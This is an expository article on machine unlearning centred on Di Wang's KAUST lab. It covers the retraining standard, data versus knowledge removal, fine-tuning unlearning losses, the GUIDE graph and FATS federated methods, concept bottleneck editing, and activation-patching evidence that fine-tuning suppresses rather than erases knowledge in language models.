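# Di Wang and collaborators on machine unlearning in neural networks and language models

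## Machine unlearning and Di Wang's lab

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or chosen knowledge, from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Early work dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and with users who wanted their records removed. Large language models learn from text scraped from much of the web, so people now also want to remove books, news articles and dangerous technical knowledge from them. Di Wang, a computer scientist at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, has published on the problem with his students and co-authors since 2023.

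### What people want removed

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on the article may answer factual questions about this person, who may want it to stop. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give such requests legal backing, though enforcement against language models is unsettled. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that a court later overturned the decision.

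A publisher might make a copyright request after finding that a model can reproduce passages of the Harry Potter novels. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget Harry Potter. Their results were promising, but other researchers found that some of the information was still in the model. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

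Requests to remove hazardous knowledge come from developers and governments. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the example of a biology assistant that could help someone overcome the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon. Here the developer wants the model to lack a body of technical knowledge. The request covers that knowledge whatever its source, which matters a good deal for what "removal" can mean.

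### Retraining as the standard

The *forget set* is the training data to be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data, whose effect on the model should stay. Training a new model on the retain set alone would satisfy any deletion request, since data that was never used to train a model cannot influence it. But retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, and a company that receives deletion requests every week would have to do it every week, which is why the field of machine unlearning exists.

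Retraining still serves as the standard of comparison. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. *Exact unlearning* produces models with the same distribution as retraining would. *Approximate unlearning* aims only to come close, usually by adjusting the existing weights. A common way to make "close" precise borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one record can affect a computation's result. Write $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$ for the model that training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ yields on data $D$ without the forget set $F$, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the output of the unlearning method. Then for every set $B$ of possible weights,

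$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U} \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning. Larger values allow more difference.

Checking this condition on a language model is nearly impossible because it would take a great many retrained copies. Maini and colleagues therefore built a task small enough to retrain. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. They then had the models unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. For each question about a removed author, they computed the ratio of the probability a model gives to wrong answers to the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They then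 used a statistical test to check whether these ratios differ between the unlearned model and the one that never saw the removed authors.

When the task was to remove two authors out of 200, none of the four methods tested passed at the usual threshold, because the test always detected a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. With more authors to remove, some models passed, but by then they were useless for anything else. One answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running". Even a pass is modest evidence, since it means only that one test on one quantity found no difference.

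Under the retraining standard, unlearning should remove the knowledge that a model has only because it was trained on the forget set. The model does not have to get the forgotten examples wrong, since a model retrained without them may still answer some correctly if the remaining data taught it enough to work them out.

### Removing data and removing knowledge

In the position paper *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (April 2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different problems. *Untraining* removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, treats those examples as samples of a concept or behaviour and aims to remove all of it. Most of the literature, including Wang's papers, uses "unlearning" for both, so it is easier to call the first data removal and the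 second knowledge removal.

The formal difference lies in the model that serves as the reference. Let $F_{\text{full}}$ be every training example that carries the concept, of which $F$ may be a small part. Data removal should match $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$, while knowledge removal should match $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F_{\text{full}})$. The two goals coincide if the forget set already contains every relevant example. Otherwise they can lie far apart, and how far depends on how strongly the model memorised the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure of memorisation from Vitaly Feldman's work:

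$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

This is the probability that a model gives example $x_i$ its label $y_i$ after training on it, minus the probability without it. A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, since no model would give it that label without training on that example. An ordinary cat photograph among thousands scores near zero.

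If the forget set contains only ordinary examples of cats, a data-removal request should leave the model almost unchanged, because retraining without them would have produced nearly the same model. This fails completely as knowledge removal, because the model retains as much information about cats as before. Similarly, a language model can match one that was never trained on a given virology paper and still retain the paper's contents from reviews, textbooks and forum posts.

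An unlearning method can also remove too much. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a forget set of two circles and a star, in a dataset that has many other circles and few other stars. A model retrained without those three shapes still recognises circles but misses the star. A method that erases circles altogether doesn't match the retrained model, because it also destroys what other people's data legitimately taught.

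There is evidence that the confusion does harm in practice. Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to remove corrupted training data when they had identified only some of it, and methods that worked when all of it was identified failed catastrophically. Li and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-ascent methods stop a model from producing the target sentence but shift the probability to paraphrases. Whether that is a defect depends on what was requested. The same confusion affects evaluation. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a given example was in the training data, is a sensible test of data removal, but a model that passes it may still hold all of the dangerous knowledge.

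Of the requests above, the private individual's is for data removal, and so is a request to remove copyrighted sentences that a model can recite. A publisher who wanted the characters and plot removed too would be asking for knowledge removal, since many reviews and fan pages describe them. Removing hazardous knowledge is also knowledge removal, and there the retraining standard is largely hypothetical, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Xu and colleagues note that in language models generally, a fact or capability may come from unknown records, and a convenient forget set can leave out many of them. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition, which they call a sketch, needs a well-defined $F_{\text{full}}$.

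### The fine-tuning losses

Most removal methods for language models use fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further with a loss chosen to suppress the unwanted output. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which Wang co-authored, describes four such losses, all related to a simpler one called gradient ascent. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being changed gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets. Fine-tuning lowers each loss.

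*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards. Training raises the probability of the text in the data, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero. The updates therefore continue at full strength long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which general performance soon drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

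*Gradient Difference* adds a counterweight. In Maini and colleagues' version it is the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} - \mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

Hong and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different loss. Their counterweight is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal. It keeps the model's predictions on some reference text close to the original's:

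$$L_{\text{GD}}' = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda K, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Maini and colleagues call nearly the same thing KL Minimization, so results for "Gradient Difference" in different papers are not always comparable.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) comes from work on fitting language models to human preferences. It takes pairs of responses to a prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and an unfavoured one $y_l$, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, measuring both against the original model:

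$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss changes. For unlearning, the unfavoured response is the text to remove, and the preferred one can be a substitute such as "I don't know". Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable on their task and trained directly on "I don't know" answers instead.

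*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, drops the preferred response and keeps only the half of DPO that pushes down:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and it scales down an example's updates as the model forgets that example. Each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once the text's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is about 0.02 and the example has little effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 throughout and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.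 Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On the fictitious authors, NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when removing half of the data, while earlier methods had struggled to remove a tenth.

*NPO with a KL term* adds the same kind of anchor to the original model's behaviour:

$$L_{\text{NPO+KL}} = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda K.$$

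These losses are still used as baselines. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) compares its method with gradient ascent, NPO and others, and argues that teaching a model to reply "I don't know" does not remove what it knew. The objection also applies beyond refusals, because all of these losses depend only on the probabilities a model gives to text. A model can lower them either by losing a fact or by no longer retrieving it. Hong and colleagues ran their patching experiments, which copy internal activations from the original model into the unlearned one, to find out which happens.

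### Wang, his lab and the order of the studies

Wang received his doctorate from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2020, and much of his early work was on differential privacy. He joined KAUST as an assistant professor of computer science in spring 2021 and leads the Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics (PRADA) Lab, founded that year. On his own page, Wang says he aims to give machine learning and generative AI "controllable and editable memorization" of data, concepts and knowledge. He lists machine unlearning under data, alongside differential privacy, and concept editing and knowledge editing under the other two headings, but his group's studies of removal cover all three.

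Cheng-Long Wang, a doctoral student of Di Wang's who has also worked closely with Yinzhi Cao, led *Inductive Graph Unlearning* (2023), written with Mengdi Huai and Di Wang. The paper introduced GUIDE, an unlearning method for models that learn from networks of linked records. In December 2023, a leading database conference accepted a paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Youming Tao was the first author of that paper, which presents a method called FATS.

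Three lines of work began in 2024. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024), a first version of the lab's work on measurement, appeared in March. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) followed in May and covers models that predict through human-readable concepts. Lijie Hu, Chenyang Ren and Zhengyu Hu share first authorship. The language-model study by Hong and colleagues (2024) came largely from outside the lab. Yihuai Hong, of South China University of Technology, did the work as an intern at the International Digital Economy Academy in China, and Di Wang was one of two corresponding authors.

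The USENIX Security Symposium accepted the final version of the measurement work, *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, in June 2025. Its method, Interpolated Approximate Measurement, scores how completely a model has unlearned a single example. In January 2026, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* extended the concept-based work from removing data to also adding it. Hongbin Lin, Chenyang Ren and Juangui Xu are its joint first authors.

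KAUST scheduled the defence of Cheng-Long Wang's dissertation, *Provable and Measurable Machine Unlearning in Modern Learning Systems*, for 10 March 2026. According to the university's summary, the dissertation examines how to design removal methods with formal guarantees under realistic constraints, and how to measure the completeness of removal once strict guarantees are relaxed. The graph and federated studies address the guarantees, and the work on single examples addresses measurement. Both parts concern data removal, where retraining without the forget set gives a definite reference. The study by Hong and colleagues, which is not part of the dissertation, addresses knowledge removal, with targets such as "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" that the models had learned about from thousands of documents.

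## Removing data and concepts from graph, federated and concept-based models

Retraining without the forget set takes a lot of computation, partly because it repeats work that the deleted data never affected. Di Wang's group has looked for ways to skip that work in three kinds of model. GUIDE, for graphs, and FATS, for federated learning, organise the original training so that any one record affects only part of the computation. Editable concept bottleneck models keep training unchanged and use a formula to correct the trained weights, which is fast but gives a weaker guarantee.

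### Sharding, and what it does to a graph

GUIDE builds on SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer splits the training set into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Each record can influence only the model trained on its shard, so deleting the record requires retraining only that model. To reduce retraining further, the developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy after each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

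Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but as the survey *SoK* (2026) points out, it also means training and maintaining more models, each with less data. For ordinary tables and text, the loss of accuracy can be small. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that on Covertype, a standard tabular dataset, going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%.

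Graphs are much harder to split. A graph is a network of nodes, such as people or payments, joined by edges. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and repeats this step to bring in information from more distant nodes. An edge is lost if its two ends fall into different shards, which happens to about 19 edges in 20 when there are 20 random shards. In *Inductive Graph Unlearning*, a graph attention network (a common type) correctly classified 89.0% of the papers in the citation dataset Cora after training on the whole graph, but only 31.9% with 20 random shards.

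GraphEraser, which Min Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, splits the graph into shards of limited size, keeping connected nodes together where it can. It also learns how much weight to give each shard's model in the final prediction. It assumes a *transductive* setting, in which the nodes to be labeled are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges. It adds all of these test nodes to every shard, which gives each model a good deal of extra structure.

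In the *inductive* setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as when a fraud detector has to classify new transactions. Each shard is then a small fragment of the graph, often with an uneven mix of labels. On the same Cora test, GraphEraser's two versions reached only 38.9% and 34.1%, barely better than random shards.

### How GUIDE splits and repairs a graph

GUIDE looks for shards that are *balanced*, meaning equal in size, and *fair*, meaning that each has the same mix of labels as the whole graph. If $|C_s|$ nodes carry label $s$ and there are $v$ shards, a perfect partition puts $|C_s|/v$ of those nodes in every shard. Among such partitions, GUIDE tries to find one that cuts few edges:

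$$\min_H \operatorname{Tr}(H^\top L H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H^\top H = I, \quad F^\top H = \tilde{M}.$$

Here $H$ records which shard each node belongs to, and $L$ is a matrix built from the edges, so the quantity on the left grows as the partition cuts more edges. $F$ records the labels, and $\tilde{M}$ holds the scaled target counts. This problem is too hard to solve quickly if each node must belong to exactly one shard. GUIDE therefore lets the entries of $H$ take any value, turns the condition on labels into a penalty, and converts the result into actual shards, so balance and fairness hold only approximately. One version, GPFB-Fast, does the conversion at the end, while the other, GPFB-SR, does it jointly with the rest of the optimization, which takes longer but gives better shards.

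Balance matters because a large shard both takes more computation to retrain and is more likely to contain the node that someone wants deleted. Suppose one random node must be deleted from a graph of 100,000 nodes. With 20 equal shards, retraining covers about 5,000 nodes. If instead one shard holds 40,000 nodes and the other 19 hold about 3,158 each, the deleted node is in the large shard 40% of the time, so retraining covers an expected $0.4 \times 40{,}000 + 0.6 \times 3{,}158 \approx 17{,}900$ nodes.

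GPFB-SR's partitions had about a third of the total deviation from perfect balance and fairness that GraphEraser's had. The roughly tenfold speedup came from GPFB-Fast and varied a lot between datasets. GPFB-Fast split a set of bitcoin transaction graphs in 26 seconds, compared with 303 for the faster of GraphEraser's methods, but on a co-authorship network called CS it took 16 seconds, compared with 39.

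GUIDE then repairs the shards. It records how many neighbours each node originally had and adds an artificial neighbour for each one lost in the split. The artificial neighbour's features can be all zeros, a copy of the node's own features, or a copy scaled by a random number between 0 and 1. Copying makes sense because linked nodes tend to resemble each other. The repair never uses features from another shard, since deleted data could then have influenced more than one shard's model. In tests on Cora with three types of network, the randomly scaled copies recovered 74% of the accuracy that restoring the true neighbours would have.

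GUIDE combines the shards' predictions by weighting each shard according to how closely its graph's structure resembles the test graph's. GraphEraser learns its weights jointly, so a change to one shard means relearning all the weights, whereas GUIDE can update just one. This saves work, but the weights add little accuracy. On Cora, a plain average did about as well.

The main comparison used four citation and co-authorship networks and six types of graph neural network. On a scale where random sharding scores 0 and a single model trained on the whole graph scores 100, GraphEraser's two versions average 20 and 24, and both versions of GUIDE average between 59 and 60. Sharding still lowers performance considerably, with the graph attention network on Cora reaching 66% with GUIDE, against 89% without shards. GraphEraser beats GUIDE in a few cases, such as 83.7% against 79.7% for one type of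 graph neural network on CS. *Inductive Graph Unlearning* attributes these wins mainly to GraphEraser's unbalanced shards.

In spotting illicit bitcoin transactions in later periods, GUIDE performed similarly to the unsharded model for the first eight of 15 test periods. After that, illicit transactions were so rare that all methods had similar F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms). Deleting data with GUIDE was faster than retraining on the whole graph, but it was faster than GraphEraser only for small batches of deletions, because the artificial neighbours make each shard bigger.

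After a deletion, GUIDE retrains the affected shard's model without the deleted node and recomputes the shard's weight. It does not redo the partition, which was computed from edges and labels that included the node. The node may therefore have influenced which shards other nodes were assigned to, so *Inductive Graph Unlearning* classes GUIDE as approximate. It also classes SISA as approximate, although *SoK* counts it as exact. "Exact" seems right for SISA with random shards, because a record's content does not affect which shards the other records are assigned to. GUIDE's repair step probably leaves a small trace as well, since a node's stored neighbour count can still include a deleted neighbour from another shard.

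### FATS and total variation stability

GUIDE has no theorem about how close its result is to retraining. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning* that their method, FATS, is exact. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, called clients. These clients train it further on their own data, and the server averages the results. Youming Tao and Cheng-Long Wang contributed equally to the paper, and Tao did part of the work as an intern at KAUST.

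The proof depends on *total variation stability*. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{Z} |P(Z) - Q(Z)|.$$

A training algorithm is $\rho$-stable if adding or removing one record changes its output distribution by at most $\rho$ in this distance. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, proposed this notion for exact unlearning and built algorithms for convex problems such as logistic regression. They note that it had appeared in earlier work on adaptive data analysis.

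Let $P$ be the distribution of models trained on all the data, and $Q$ the distribution without the deleted record. Stability helps because, by a standard result in probability, a model from $P$ and a model from $Q$ can be drawn together so that they differ with probability only $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If the distance is 0.1, the existing model can be kept as a draw from $Q$ nine times out of ten, and only the remaining tenth of deletions need retraining. This is still exact unlearning, because only the distribution of models has to match $Q$.

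FATS achieves stability by using little of the data. Suppose there are $M$ clients with $N$ records each, and training runs for $T$ steps. In each round the server picks $K$ clients at random, and each of them takes $E$ steps on random batches of $b$ records. Then the two stability parameters, for clients and for single records (samples), are

$$\rho_C = \frac{KT}{EM}, \qquad \rho_S = \frac{bKT}{NM}.$$

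The first is the average number of times the server picks a given client during the whole run, and the second is the average number of times a given record enters a batch. The chance that training ever uses a record is therefore at most $\rho_S$. This explains why deletion takes little computation, but it is also the method's main limitation, because with $\rho_S = 0.25$, on average at least three quarters of the records have no effect on the model.

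To delete a single record, the client that holds it checks the log of past batches. If no batch included the record, the model stays as it is. Otherwise, training restarts from the first step that used the record. To delete a whole client, the server finds the first round the client took part in and restarts training from there.

The main theorem states that both procedures are exact, for the saved logs as well as the model, and that $w$ requests trigger retraining with probability at most $w\rho_S$ for records and $w\rho_C$ for clients. It does not require a convex loss, so it covers neural networks. But the bound weakens quickly as requests build up. With $\rho_S = 0.25$, it reaches 1 at the fourth request.

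Communication is usually the bottleneck in federated learning. Like standard federated averaging, FATS reduces it by having each client take $E$ steps before sending anything back, so $T$ steps need only $T/E$ rounds of communication. $E$ cannot be too large, because clients with different data would drift towards different models.

Tao and colleagues also bound the loss of accuracy, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss function, the noise in the gradients and how much the clients' data differ. Their bound on the remaining optimisation error is of order $1/\sqrt{\rho_S M N}$ and does not vanish with longer training. Since $\rho_S M N$ is the total number of times that training uses a record, this error mostly reflects learning from less data. The bound does not depend on the client parameter $\rho_C$, so making client deletion less computationally demanding need not reduce accuracy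 if each client has enough records.

Tao and colleagues tested FATS on four image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) split among 100 simulated clients, and on two datasets made for federated learning, one of handwriting (FEMNIST) and one of lines from Shakespeare. Before any deletion, FATS matched or beat ordinary federated averaging. They then deleted 5 or 10 records or clients at once, because a single request might not have triggered any retraining. FATS lost less accuracy than full retraining or a faster approximate method, and recovered sooner. On the handwriting data, deleting clients with FATS took less than half as long as full retraining, even in the slowest setting.

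The basic version of FATS must store every batch and every intermediate model. A lighter version stores one bit for each record and each client, showing whether training used it, and retrains from the beginning when necessary. Both versions have the same theoretical limit on expected running time.

In *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (October 2026), including Tao and Di Wang, extended the framework to training that avoids computing gradients. Each client compares the loss at two nearby settings of the weights to estimate which way to adjust them, and sends back only a short list of numbers. One version handles deletions much as FATS does. Another adds random noise to every update, so that an update based on a deleted record is sometimes about as likely without that record. The method can then keep the update with a probability chosen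 so that the result is still exact.

Yin and colleagues tested both versions on language models, using Maini and colleagues' data about fictitious authors for fine-tuning. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the version with noise took 56.1% less time than retraining over a series of deletions, and the version without noise took 22.5% less. On CIFAR-10 the reductions were only 12.4% and 2.2%, and the models classified about a fifth of the images correctly. The deletions on Llama cover only the fine-tuning data, so whatever the model learned in pretraining stays.

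### Editing a concept bottleneck model

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts in two steps. A concept predictor turns the input into concepts, which are features people can understand, and a label predictor, usually a linear formula, turns these into the answer. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, and the answer is a grade of osteoarthritis. A doctor can check the concepts and may find that some of the training data was wrong.

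Hu and colleagues study three levels of edit. The smallest corrects a concept label, which is one annotation on one image. A concept-level edit removes a whole concept, for instance because it turned out to be irrelevant. A data-level edit removes an image and all of its labels. In each case, they aim to estimate the weights that retraining would have produced.

The estimate comes from *influence functions*, a tool from statistics for working out how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the total loss on the training set. Without example $z_m$, they would be roughly

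$$\hat\theta_{-m} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_m; \hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

A simple model, the average, illustrates the size of the error. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. Without it, the true mean is $(50 - 14)/9 = 4$. With squared error as the loss, the formula gives $5 + (5 - 14)/10 = 4.1$. The estimate is 0.1 too high because the formula uses the curvature of the loss over all ten numbers, including the 14. The error shrinks as the dataset grows and increases with the share of the data removed.

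In a concept bottleneck model, any change to the concept predictor also changes the inputs of the label predictor. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the new concept predictor first and then adjust the label predictor. Removing an image requires two corrections to the label predictor, one for the missing example and one for the altered concepts. Removing a concept reduces the number of weights, which their estimation formula cannot handle, so they keep the concept's place and fix its value at zero. A zero adds nothing to a linear formula, so they can delete the empty place afterwards without changing any prediction.

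The method is approximate even without a neural network, as the example of the average shows. Neural networks add further error because their loss is not convex and $H$ may have no usable inverse. Hu and colleagues replace $H$ with a related matrix that always has an inverse, and approximate that matrix with EK-FAC to save time. They prove limits on the error for the concept predictor, and these limits are tolerable under some conditions. They do not prove that the edited model has the same distribution as a retrained one.

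On a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, they corrected one annotation on 3% of the images, removed one concept, or removed 3% of the images:

| Edit | F1 after retraining | Time (minutes) | F1 after editing | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept label | 0.8825 | 298 | 0.8808 | 2.4 |
| Whole concept | 0.8448 | 259 | 0.8403 | 2.4 |
| Data point | 0.8811 | 319 | 0.8797 | 2.5 |

Results on photographs of birds and celebrities were similar. Every edit took less than 1% of the retraining time, and the F1 score stayed within 0.005 of the retrained model's. Without EK-FAC, the edits took about twice as long and gave worse models.

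A close F1 score is weak evidence of removal, since losing a random 3% of the images would hardly change the score. Lin and colleagues ran a more informative test when they extended the method. They gave 10% of the bird images wrong labels, trained a model on the full set, and then edited the model to remove the influence of the mislabeled images. Accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%, close to what retraining achieved.

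Lin and colleagues also removed the mislabelled images in ten rounds, starting each edit from the previous approximation. The final accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of retraining, so the errors did not build up much. Edits to whole concepts left a larger but steady gap. The same formula can add new data if its sign is reversed. When they added back a held-back tenth of the X-rays, the edited model scored 0.8806 after 2.5 minutes, compared with 0.8801 after 324 minutes of retraining.

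### Why a pretrained language model is harder

SISA, GUIDE and FATS all need preparation before training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods cannot be applied to a fully trained model, and that for language models they mostly apply to further training of a pretrained base. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), SISA-style methods are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. Pretraining normally uses most documents at least once, so almost every deletion would trigger retraining under FATS, and the method would lose most of its advantage.

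Influence functions need no such preparation, so a developer could in principle use them on a finished language model. But the full Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, and any usable substitute is a much rougher approximation than for a small image classifier. Like the other methods for deleting data, influence functions also need the actual examples to remove, so they are of little use for removing knowledge, where no complete list of examples exists.

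## Does fine-tuning erase knowledge from a language model?

Fine-tuning can make unwanted text less likely without removing the knowledge behind it. Hong and colleagues tested whether this happens by taking models that had apparently forgotten a subject, restoring one component of the original model at a time, and measuring how much of the original output returned.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

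A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and layer $\ell$ adds two things to it:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^\ell + A^\ell + M^\ell.$$

$A^\ell$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. $M^\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, which works on one token at a time. When a model answers "Who wrote Harry Potter?", attention carries information about "Harry Potter" to the position where the answer will appear, and the feed-forward layers supply much of what the model has learned about the books.

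Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a feed-forward layer works like a memory with keys and values:

$$M^\ell = \sum_i m_i^\ell v_i^\ell, \qquad m^\ell = f(W_K^\ell x^\ell).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_K^\ell$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the input $x^\ell$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The *MLP coefficient* $m_i^\ell$ measures how strongly the input matches key $i$ and sets how much of the *value vector* $v_i^\ell$ the layer adds to the hidden state. Each value vector makes certain tokens more likely.

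Suppose one value vector promotes "Rowling" and has a coefficient of 5 when someone asks about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning could stop the model from answering "Rowling" by changing that vector, or by lowering its coefficient to 0 without changing the vector. It could also change attention so that too little information about "Harry Potter" reaches the position where the model produces the answer.

### The restoration experiments

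Hong and colleagues tested these three explanations separately. They restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, without deliberately changing the other two. Restoring value vectors means copying weights. Coefficients and attention outputs are activations, which the model computes for each input. Copying activations from one model or run into another is called *activation patching*.

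The team tested LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B on ten well-known concepts each, including Harry Potter and Star Wars for LLaMA and eBay and diabetes for OLMo. They fine-tuned the models with DPO or Gradient Difference on thousands of passages about these concepts, taken from OLMo's pretraining data and a public replica of LLaMA's. They then asked ten questions per concept, compared the models over the next 30 generated tokens, and restored five consecutive layers at a time.

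Their measure, the *Knowledge Recovery Score* (KRS), compares logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. If $L$ stands for the original model's logits, $L^*$ for the unlearned model's and $L^{*o}$ for those after restoration, then

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L^{*o}, L)}{\text{MSE}(L^{*}, L)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference, averaged over tokens and questions. If restoration reduces this difference from 10 to 2, the KRS is 0.8. Because the differences are squared, the typical gap between logits is then still $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of what it was. The score also measures closeness to the original output and not whether the answer is correct.

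Restoring attention in one layer gives later layers a better input, so they may compute better coefficients. A stricter version of the experiment therefore held the other two components at their unlearned values in the restored layers and all later ones.

| Restored component | KRS, first test | KRS, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3, and above 0.4 at best | about 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
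| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention together | above 0.9 | – |

Attention contributed little by itself, so most of its effect in the first test came through the coefficients. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model uses it, mainly through the coefficients of the last layers. They suggest that adjusting coefficients lowers the loss faster than rewriting the value vectors.

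Every answer passes through those last layers, so this kind of change should affect unrelated answers too. The team tested this with DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL term, and Gradient Difference. After each pass through the training data, they used BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, to compare the model's answers with those it gave before unlearning. As overlap fell on the target questions, it also fell on 50 unrelated ones. Hong and colleagues describe this as damage to unrelated abilities, but BLEU also falls when a model gives a correct answer in different words, so the test doesn't show how many of the unrelated answers became wrong.

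### Does patching put the answer back in?

The patched coefficients come from the original model, which is a problem for the conclusion. By the last three layers, the original model has done nearly all of its processing and has probably already computed the answer, "Rowling". Copying its coefficients at that point may give the patched model that answer. A model that had lost every link between Rowling and Harry Potter, but could still write her name in other contexts, might also score well.

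Restoring the original value vectors recovered almost nothing, so altered value vectors can't be the only thing blocking the answer. This doesn't show that the vectors are undamaged, because if the coefficient of the "Rowling" vector is 0, restoring that vector has no effect however badly fine-tuning had damaged it. The coefficient test partly resolves this. It used the unlearned model's own value vectors and the output largely returned, so the value vectors in the last layers must still work.

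The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where earlier work by Geva and colleagues suggests that models recall facts. Restoring coefficients from about layer 20 onward also helped in the first test, but the highest scores came from the end of the network. Restoring five layers at a time could miss small changes spread across the value vectors of all layers.

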